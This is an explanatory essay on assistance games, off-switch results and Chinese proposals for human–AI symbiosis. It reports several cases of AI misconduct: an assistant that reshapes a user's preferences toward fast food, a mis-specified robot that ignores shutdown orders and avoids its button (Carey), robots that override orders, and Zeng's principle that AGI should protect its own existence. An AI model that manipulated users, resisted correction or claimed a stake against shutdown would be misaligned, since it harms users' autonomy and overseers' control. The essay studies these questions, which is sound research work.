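# Assistance games and human–AI co-alignment: should an AI treat human values as fixed or as open to change?

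## What are assistance games, symbiosis and co-alignment?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. An assistance game models that aim mathematically as a cooperative game in which a human and an AI share the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is. Two-way alignment is a broader family of approaches in which people and AI adapt to each other, whether or not their values change. Some supporters prefer the name co-alignment. The most far-reaching version comes from Yi Zeng and colleagues in Beijing, who want humans and very advanced AI to live in a lasting symbiosis, a single society whose values both have shaped.

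*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an everyday case in which these approaches differ. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

An assistance-games researcher would say that Alice has one fixed goal, some balance of health and pleasure, and that both requests are evidence about it. A researcher in two-way alignment would add that Alice also has things to learn, such as what her assistant does with a standing order and how to word one whose results she can accept. Zeng and his colleagues write about whole societies rather than individuals, but on their view Alice's values may change, and it may be proper for living with AI to help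 change them.

### Rewards, policies, preferences and values

Researchers model what a person wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For example, a salad might score 9 for health and 4 for pleasure, and a burger 2 for health and 9 for pleasure. If Alice gives health a weight θ between 0 and 1, and gives pleasure the rest, the salad is worth 9θ + 4(1 − θ) to her and the burger 2θ + 9(1 − θ). She prefers the salad at θ = 0.7, by 7.5 to 4.1, and the burger at θ = 0.3, by 6.9 to 5.5. The unknown number θ, called the reward parameter, determines which reward function Alice has.

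A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, for instance "salad at home, anything at a party". People can change their policy while θ stays the same. If Alice finds out that the salad comes drenched in oil, she may stop ordering it even though she cares about her health as much as before.

An assistant cannot look θ up, but it can watch what Alice does and infer a reward function that would explain her behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. If she picks the salad, θ is probably above 0.42, the point at which the two dinners tie, and her choices from other menus narrow the range. The assistant should not adopt her tastes as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that gave assistance games their other name, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot can learn from people's mornings that they want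 coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself.

People make mistakes, so these methods usually assume that a person picks the better option often but not always. In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). With β = 1 and θ = 0.7, Alice orders the burger about 3 per cent of the time.

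Suppose the assistant sees Alice choose one salad in January and one burger in March. If it assumes θ is fixed and starts by treating all its values as equally likely, its best-fitting estimate is 0.42, which would mean Alice doesn't care which dinner she gets. If her θ really went from 0.7 to 0.3, that estimate is wrong for both months, and more data of the same kind would only make the assistant more confident in it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists more detailed models of human error, but they all assume that the person's policy stays the same over time, which is stricter than assuming a fixed θ.

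A preference ranks particular options, while values are the more lasting standards behind the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of a value as a belief about desirable ends or ways of behaving that holds across situations and guides how people choose and judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons. So if a doctor tells Alice that her health scare was a false alarm, she may come to prefer a burger without any change in what she values.

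The formal models mostly blur this distinction. Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A result about changes in θ is therefore not necessarily a result about changes in values.

### Four things "humans adapt" can mean

Calls for humans to adapt to AI sound alike and ask for very different things.

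People can learn to teach the AI without changing what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches teaches it poorly. She would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and tell it what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. This takes more time now but gets her better coffee later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the word "pedagogic" for actions that a person picks partly for what they convey, which the robot must read as deliberate hints. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human–AI collaboration, describes the human as a teacher who keeps revising her approach.

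People can learn how the AI works. Suppose Alice discovers that her assistant judges dishes by their names and counts anything with "garden" in it as healthy, so she starts checking the ingredients herself. Much of what Shen and colleagues call aligning humans to AI is this kind of learning, including basic AI literacy, a more accurate mental picture of the system and a better sense of when to trust it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, counts 12 in which only the human adapts, including one where people form their picture of an AI from descriptions of how it behaves. In 8 works only the AI adapts, in 7 both do, and in the other 23 neither does. Adapting to an AI can also be risky, because repeated exposure to its advice can erode the particular knowledge that made the person a useful partner.

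A human and an AI assistant can settle on shared conventions. Suppose Alice orders dinner by sending her assistant either a star or a circle. Either sign could mean salad, whatever her tastes, as long as both of them use the same code. If each picks one of the two possible codes at random, they understand each other half the time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who have a common goal but no common language. The difficulty is that the human's actions usually both get something done and show the assistant what she wants, and the best action for one purpose may be a bad one for the other.

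Finally, people's values themselves can change. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, write that human values "need to be adaptable to change" to keep pace with AI as it evolves. That might involve, for example, respecting the privacy of future AI systems as long as human safety is not at stake, as Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) ask in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. Someone who thinks of AI systems as appliances would have to start caring about their privacy, which doesn't matter to her now.

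Assistance games assume that the human's values are fixed, but they allow her policy and her beliefs about the machine to change. Alice can become a better teacher, trust her assistant more wisely and agree on a code with it while θ stays at 0.7. The human in these games often earns more reward by adapting. Shen and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both complain that mainstream alignment runs in one direction, but this is true of assistance games only with respect to values.

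In practice, it is hard to tell whether a person's standards have changed or the person has only now noticed them. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses what Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift, in which users' standards change as they work with a model's outputs. For example, an editor might grade AI summaries on brevity and, after fifty summaries, begin to mark them down for leaving out names. Her marks would look the same whether she had acquired a new standard or had held it all along and needed bad examples to notice it.

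### Three assumptions about values

Suppose values do move. It then matters a good deal what moves them.

The original assistance game treats human values as fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with θ, a "static" parameter that is set at random before play begins and that the human can see but the robot cannot. One can use this model without believing that people's values never change. The simplification is harmless when an assistant helps in the kitchen for an afternoon, but much harder to defend when someone talks to it every day for ten years.

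Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relax the assumption slightly. Their θ can take a new value in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance, so nothing the human or the assistant does can affect it. This is independent value change. For example, Alice's tastes change as she grows older, moves to another city and has a child, and the assistant has to keep up with changes that would have happened anyway.

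That restriction matters because the same researchers prove that if preferences can respond to earlier play, and do so in the least helpful way possible, some very simple games defeat every learning method. One such game has three possible preferences and only two signals. For any sequence of preferences, some code chosen in hindsight would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. Yet an opponent who picks each new preference based on past play can hold the pair to an expected success rate of one-half for as long as they play. Alice is not trying to defeat her own assistant, so this worst case does not predict how real people will behave. It does show that a guarantee for values that change independently of the game does not carry over to values that respond to it.

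In the third case, the AI's own actions are among the causes of change. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting a person's next θ depend on what the AI does now. In their continuation of Alice's story, the developers trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first instruction and supports the fast food, scoring well by changing what satisfies her. Alice ends up sincerely content, but when she gave the instruction she would have found this outcome horrifying.

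To say that the assistant changed Alice, we have to say what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare her with a do-nothing baseline, which is how her θ would have developed if the AI had taken no action. If she would have tired of her diet by March anyway, the burger in March reflects independent change, but if she would have kept to the diet without the assistant's soothing, it reflects influence. More precisely, an AI influences a person when it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would have been under the baseline. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the same Alice both with and without the assistant, and for some systems it is unclear what "no action" would be.

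Whether AI changes people's values is a separate question from whether it should. Carroll and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both expect human values to shift as people live with AI. Carroll's Berkeley group treats the shift mainly as a hazard, though it accepts that a tutor or therapy chatbot is meant to have some influence. Zeng's group considers the shift necessary for a good future.

### "Chinese" and "Western"

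These two labels describe where people did the work, not national schools of thought. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote both the paper that defined θ as static and the paper featuring Alice, which challenges that assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, at universities in the United States and Britain, go further and deny that preferences are the right target for alignment at all. Hua Shen led the large review of two-way alignment while at the University of Michigan. By the time of *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen and Pataranutaporn, 2025), she was at NYU Shanghai and writing with a colleague at MIT.

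Researchers outside Beijing also use the word "symbiosis". At the University of Bari, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi (2024) use it in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI* for a programme meant to put humans back at the centre. Within China, Xia Yonghong (2025) writes about moving from value alignment to "value symbiosis" in *人工智能伦理治理范式*. Xia starts from machines that generate their own values and might turn out hostile, and proposes two principles for designing AI, mutual benefit in survival and mutual recognition in values. Zeng, Lu and Sun, by contrast, also list separate duties for humans.

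## How does an assistance game work, and what does it hold fixed?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as a list of parts. In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies, and the robot does not know how much the human prefers paperclips to staples.

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
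| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | The human makes two items in any mix; the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the pile |
| Θ | The possible "static reward parameters", which only the human observes | Numbers θ between 0 and 1 |
| R | The reward, which both players receive | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
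| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting state and of θ | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A discount on later rewards | None |

Before the first round, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot knows which values of θ are likely. In each round, both players look at the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Then T determines the next state.

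The transition function T determines only how the state of the world changes. Nothing in the game changes θ, so "static" means in practice that the players' actions can alter anything except what the human wants.

The definition also makes the strong assumption that the human observes θ from the start, so she never has to find out what she values. She may still be unable to write it down, and the robot has to work it out from what she does. The robot's payoff is her actual reward, whether or not she notices it or says she is pleased. Neither player gets a reward for teaching or learning as such, but both will do it whenever it raises the reward they share. An older model by Alan Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's environment, so she had no reason to teach.

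### What the robot has to remember

A robot that has worked with someone for a year has seen thousands of her actions, and its best next move could in principle depend on all of them. In cooperative games where each player has private information, a player's best move generally does depend on all the actions it has seen. General algorithms for finding the best joint plan take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

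Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are much easier than that. Their proof uses a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". θ is the only thing the human knows that the coordinator doesn't. So the only useful information in the history is how probable each θ now is, and the robot can work out those probabilities itself. It follows that some best pair of policies depends only on the present state and the robot's current belief about θ.

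For example, suppose a human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that starts with all values of θ equally likely and sees the human make two staples will then believe that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. If the robot will get no further chance to learn, its best policy is to act as though θ were 1/6.

Because θ is static, something the human did on the first morning can count for as much as evidence about it as something she did yesterday. This is efficient when her values don't change, but when they do, it leads to confident errors like the one caused by Alice's salad in January and burger in March.

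The proof also assumes that the players can agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person this way, and they leave open how two separate learners would find a good pair of policies. Even when the players can plan jointly, the problem remains hard to compute for any world of realistic size.

### Paperclips, staples and teaching

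In the office-supplies game, each player acts once, and the human goes first. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00.

But the robot is watching, and it makes far more items than she does. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it infers that she cares about both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

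If the person makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. If the person makes two staples and the robot then makes 90 more, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. Anyone whose θ is between those values should make one of each. Someone who ignored the robot would have reason to do so only at θ = 0.5.

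Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person being watched acts as if she were alone. A robot built on that assumption would conclude from one paperclip and one staple that θ is exactly 0.5. The mistake is harmless in this game, but it shows that a sensible user has a reason to break the assumption her robot relies on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tell designers to expect users to break it.

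The idea was also tested in simulation, on a grid where some squares are worth more than others. A simulated expert walked straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. A simulated teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward than robots that learned from the expert. They did best when they expected the human to be fairly reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best route.

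So the human in an assistance game already adapts to the machine. She changes what she makes because of what the robot will infer from it, but her θ stays at 0.49.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off, whatever the goal is. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason, using a model in which a robot makes a single decision. The robot can take a proposed action immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

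Suppose Alice's assistant is deciding whether to cancel a restaurant booking that doesn't fit her diet. With probability 0.6, she would be glad and cancelling is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4, the dinner is a friend's birthday and cancelling is worth −20. Alice knows which case is true.

- If the assistant cancels without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
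- If it proposes the cancellation and waits, Alice allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is the best option because Alice's decision removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities: the expected gain the robot would forgo by shutting down (here 6) and the expected loss it would risk by acting (here 8). Neither can be negative, so if the human judges perfectly, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to both the good and the bad outcome.

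This holds even for a confident robot. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure that Alice wants the booking cancelled, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and reaches zero at complete certainty.

The assistant has a reason to respect the switch only if the person pressing it knows something about the action's value that the assistant does not. Suppose instead that the power fails half the time, whatever Alice wants. Waiting is then worth −1, and the assistant would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison, with lightning in place of the power failure.

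Whether an assistant should wait for Alice depends on how good her judgment is. Suppose she decides correctly with probability q, whether the cancellation is good or bad. For the first assistant, waiting is now worth 14q − 8, which beats switching off if she is right more than 57 per cent of the time. For the assistant that is 95 per cent sure, waiting is worth 10.5q − 1. That has to beat the 8.5 from acting immediately, so she must be right more than 90 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible.

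When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ² × k − |μ| × c, where k measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value to her rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the human has good judgment, and less valuable when the robot has a strong opinion and the human often overrules it.

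A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants chooses badly among its options, so designers shouldn't make their machines as uncertain as possible. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from excess uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging because capable systems have a great many.

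### When deference fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed several conditions for their result, and later researchers removed them one at a time.

The first assumption to be relaxed was that the robot makes only one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn about θ from each one. It proves that the best such robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot learns enough about what she wants to recognise mistaken orders, and it serves her better by ignoring them. In the paper's simulations, obedience fell steadily with experience until the robot followed only the orders that were actually best. As the robot learns θ, it loses the uncertainty that made it defer.

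That is fine if the robot's model of her is right. If the model lacks something she cares about, Milli and colleagues found that the robot obeys less than it should. Suppose Alice orders an assistant to keep her booking at a bad, greasy restaurant for a friend's sake. If the assistant's model includes only health and pleasure, no value of θ explains her order, so the assistant overrides it. Adding features she doesn't care about makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models with too many features over ones with too few.

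An outright programming error is worse, as an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the risky action's value when θ = 1 as +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ. An order to shut down doesn't stop it, because the order can only change its belief about θ, and by its calculations shutting down isn't the better choice for any θ. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at best.

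Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command, which makes the human's expected payoff positive again, at 0.9. This works until the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the states where the button is available. Carey concludes that theorems about well-informed robots cannot replace a working shutdown button. I think this is the most serious objection, because people want an off switch mainly for when something in the design has gone wrong.

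Deference can also fail when nothing is wrong with either player. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a user wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. Running new code on the old system crashes it and is worth −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system and is worth −1.

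If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So an assistant with exactly the right goal, serving a perfectly rational user, should sometimes act without asking her. Giving the user more information can also make the best assistant defer to her less, as Garber and colleagues show with constructed cases. They keep the assumption that asking itself carries no penalty. Earlier work had shown that the original result depends on this assumption.

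Other work examines how much of the result holds under weaker assumptions about people and machines. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five summary statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn what people actually prefer.

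In all of these models, the action's value to the human is fixed before the robot acts. An AI that can change what the human wants has options that these models don't include.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the block-building video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The plan, θ, specifies one of ten block types, counting air, for every cell of an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

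An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing. It didn't know the plan, so early in training it usually lost points by placing blocks. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from acting on the prediction. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next move from everything that has happened so far. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, then uses those predictions to test sequences of moves. The predicted plan serves as the belief about θ because it gives a probability for each type of block in each cell.

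The assistant also needs a model of how people play. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and made a model that combined imitation of their moves with planning. Models designed only to achieve the goal as well as possible predicted real players' moves badly and built much faster than the players did.

With that simulated player, the finished assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent and saved the player four actions. In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and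 the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that assistance games can scale, though it comes from a single game. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training for chatbots, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games would improve on RLHF because the assistant's score depends on the user's real goal, so fooling her doesn't raise the score. They propose to train chatbots this way, with a written task as θ. One language model would play the user, and another, which is given the task, would judge the result. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that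 the user never sees, and the assistant would score higher by fixing bugs that she hasn't noticed.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) addresses part of that programme. It describes an assistant that can both act and ask its user clarifying questions, with the user's intent written in ordinary language. The assistant's internal model of the user differs by design from the simulator that stands in for the user in the tests, because no real assistant would have a perfect model of its user.

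Both projects start with a fixed goal. The Minecraft players had a house to build, and they couldn't decide halfway through that they wanted a balcony instead, whether the idea was their own or came from something the assistant had built. Fixing the goal makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves out much of what happens when people make things together.

### One move that settles the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, instead studies a problem small enough to solve exactly. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. One has both new blocks at the side, and the other has one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

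Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is working as if alone calculates that this move was certain under the first shape and had an even chance under the second. If it first gave the first shape probability b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). When b = 0.2, the new probability is one-third, so the robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its own block on top. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also builds the second shape. Whenever b is below one-third, she cannot get the shape she wants.

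The proposed robot assumes instead that she chooses her move with its response in mind. Only someone who wants the second shape can start on top without losing anything by it. The robot therefore takes a block on top to mean the second shape and a block at the side to mean the first, so it can identify the shape she wants from one move, whatever it believed beforehand. The paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible policies whenever every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. It takes about as much computation as planning with the goal already known.

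Those conditions are demanding, and the method does not yet handle moves that suit two goals at once. Its only test was this block-building task. The robot can also see a hint where the human gave none. Someone who wants the second shape and has never thought about signals may well start at the side, and the robot will then confidently build the wrong thing. In response to this kind of worry, the paper argues that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which leaves them with more control over the outcome. That seems right for people who have learned how the robot interprets their moves. Here too, the human gets better help by adapting her policy while her goal stays fixed.

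### Preferences that change every round

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, also in July 2026, present learning algorithms for independent value change, where θ can change from round to round but the whole sequence is fixed before play. In each round, the human sees her current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward.

The researchers measure success against the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen knowing every preference that came up. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that pair's total reward, minus a loss from learning. This loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Over ten thousand times as many rounds, the total loss from learning grows roughly a thousandfold, or only about a hundredfold if the human and the AI agree beforehand on how the human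 will announce a change of code.

The 63 per cent figure comes from the difficulty of choosing the assistant's responses. The assistant's policy is in effect a codebook with one response for each signal the human can send. With ten signals, it can offer at most ten responses, and it should pick the ten that together suit as many of her preferences as possible. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem, and they have proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best solution unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to assistance. An efficient method can guarantee 63 per cent because each added response helps less than the one before, and good approximation methods exist for problems with that property.

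The human works out a good codebook from her past preferences and changes it rarely, while the assistant separately learns how to respond to each of her signals and adjusts quickly when she changes it. Her preferences can change abruptly from round to round as long as the way she expresses them stays steady. The guarantee assumes that she also follows an algorithm, which few people would do.

This guarantee fails when preferences respond to earlier play. In the game with three preferences and two signals, suppose the assistant correctly identifies each of two preferences more than half the time. It must then usually interpret each signal as one of those two, so it identifies the third at most half the time, whichever signal the human uses. An opponent who has watched the play so far can always find such a preference and choose it next. Randomising does not prevent this, because neither player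 knows the outcome of the other's random choice.

A fixed code could have succeeded in two-thirds of rounds, and the pair falls short of that by at least one round in six. That is at least 100 lost rounds in 600 and 1,000 in 6,000, so more practice never closes the gap. With ten preferences and nine signals, the shortfall is at least four rounds in ten. The proof requires the human to have fewer signals than preferences, so it doesn't cover someone who can express every distinction she cares about.

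The hindsight comparison measures how much better another pair of policies would have served the preferences that actually came up. If preferences depend on how the game is played, the other pair would have faced different preferences, so the comparison also no longer measures how much better off the human could have been.

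## What do Chinese proposals for symbiosis ask humans to change?

The guarantees for assistance games fail once people's preferences respond to what an AI does. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences expects this to happen and wants people to prepare for it. The group asks humans to count advanced AI systems among the beings whose interests matter, to change their laws accordingly, and eventually to work out new values together with those systems. The last change applies only once AI matches human ability in every kind of thinking, which is how Zeng defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), or exceeds it in every kind (superintelligence).

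### Duties for humans, for AI and for both

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* has eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. It treats AGI and superintelligence as alive by definition. It describes a future society with a core made up of AGI, superintelligence, natural humans, technologically enhanced humans, and "digital humans", meaning minds copied into computers.

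| Principle for humans | What it asks | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for life | Protect artificial animals and plants too, and don't threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence for humanity's overall benefit | Whose survival counts |
| Empathy | Don't do to AI what people wouldn't want AI to do to them | Whose treatment counts |
| Respect for AI privacy | Leave an AI's private information alone unless human safety is really at stake | Attitudes to owning and inspecting AI |
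| No discrimination | Don't be prejudiced against more intelligent beings, or against less intelligent humans | Attitudes to status |
| Creators' responsibility | Check and verify the systems people build | Conduct only |
| Legal adaptation | Write laws for a society with several kinds of members | Institutions |

The last two proposals require nothing that an assistance-games researcher would refuse. The first requires the most because, under it, a government would be wrong to wipe out all AGI for the sake of a richer human society, though it makes an exception for extreme risks to human existence.

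The principles for AI are that it should protect people from harm, obey the law and match or surpass humans in empathy. AGI should also protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't endanger humans or other intelligent beings, unless it has broken the law and a legal decision goes against it. This is hard to reconcile with the off-switch game, where the robot lets a human switch it off because it has no stake in the outcome apart from hers. Under Zeng's principles, a law-abiding AGI would have its own stake, and someone who found it merely inconvenient would have no clear right to turn it off.

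Under the shared principles, humans and AI should respect each other's autonomy and draw up the rules of their society together. They should reconcile conflicting interests through empathy and altruism. The principles don't specify who gives way if the two sides still disagree after trying this.

### Outside oversight and an inner conscience

Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper on "super co-alignment" describes how to build an AI fit for this society. The first of the method's two parts is external oversight. Interpretable automated tools detect and correct the AI's departures from human values, while humans make the final decisions. The system follows human values as they change, so this part differs from a classic assistance game mainly in letting θ change.

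The second part is an inner morality. The AI first acquires a sense of self, which covers its body, past experience and the effects of its actions. It then learns to tell itself from others, work out what they think and share what they feel. Moral intuition and reasoning are supposed to develop from these abilities. Zeng and colleagues compare the process to teaching a child and want it to begin while people can still control the AI.

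They object that assistance games rely solely on human feedback. "Feedback" is too narrow, because a robot in an assistance game can learn from anything the human does, as the Minecraft assistant did from its player's building. But the objection has some force, because beyond its starting assumptions the robot learns about θ only from human behaviour. If people can't foresee the harm in what they ask for, their behaviour won't reveal it, whereas an AI with its own sense of harm might notice it.

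That sense of harm could also be wrong. Zeng and colleagues concede that an AI acting on its own idea of justice would often depart from what people prefer in moral dilemmas. They therefore want human overseers to set the priorities in such cases, so the AI would again rely on human judgment.

In the lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng links the inner part to the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). Wang taught in four sentences that the mind in itself is neither good nor evil, that good and evil appear when intentions form, that people know one from the other through conscience, and that a moral person acts on this knowledge. Zeng takes from him the idea that social problems begin when people fail to understand themselves and their relation to the world.

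The analogy is weaker for machines than for people, because Wang thought moral knowledge was innate, and an artificial network has only what its design and training put there. For humans, Wang's teaching also suggests a smaller change than adopting new values, which is to live up to a conscience they already have.

### What the empathy experiments tested

Two projects from the group test parts of the inner morality in simple machines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) borrows an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The paper's agent moves around a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for every step. It gets no points for saving anyone or for sparing the vats.

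The agent's other motives come from imagining different goals. As it explores, it estimates how good each situation would be under a set of random goals. It sometimes climbs into a vat and gets stuck, so it learns that being stuck is bad for almost any goal. It then applies the same estimates to the figure trapped in another vat, and earns an extra reward for actions that would improve that figure's prospects. A separate penalty discourages actions that reduce the agent's own prospects under the random goals, which makes it less likely to break things.

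Tong and colleagues tested each motive separately. The table gives their results for a layout where saving the trapped figure requires a detour and for one where the vats are empty.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Figure rescued, with a detour | Vats left whole, nobody inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0% | 4% |
| Goal, with the penalty for damage | 0% | 99.5% |
| Goal, with empathy | 99.8% | 0.7% |
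| All three | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The two added motives have different effects, and the agent needs both. But the designers choose the weight of each. When they set both weights to 1, the lowest value they tried, the agent went back to smashing empty vats to save time.

The agent also never learns what the trapped figure wants. Tong and colleagues considered inferring other people's goals with inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind assistance games, but rejected it as too complex and slow. Their shortcut works because nearly everyone wants to get out of a vat. If someone had climbed into one to cool off, the same agent would have smashed it, whereas an assistance-game robot could have taken her staying there as evidence that she liked it. Tong and colleagues say that their mechanism doesn't depend on understanding human morality.

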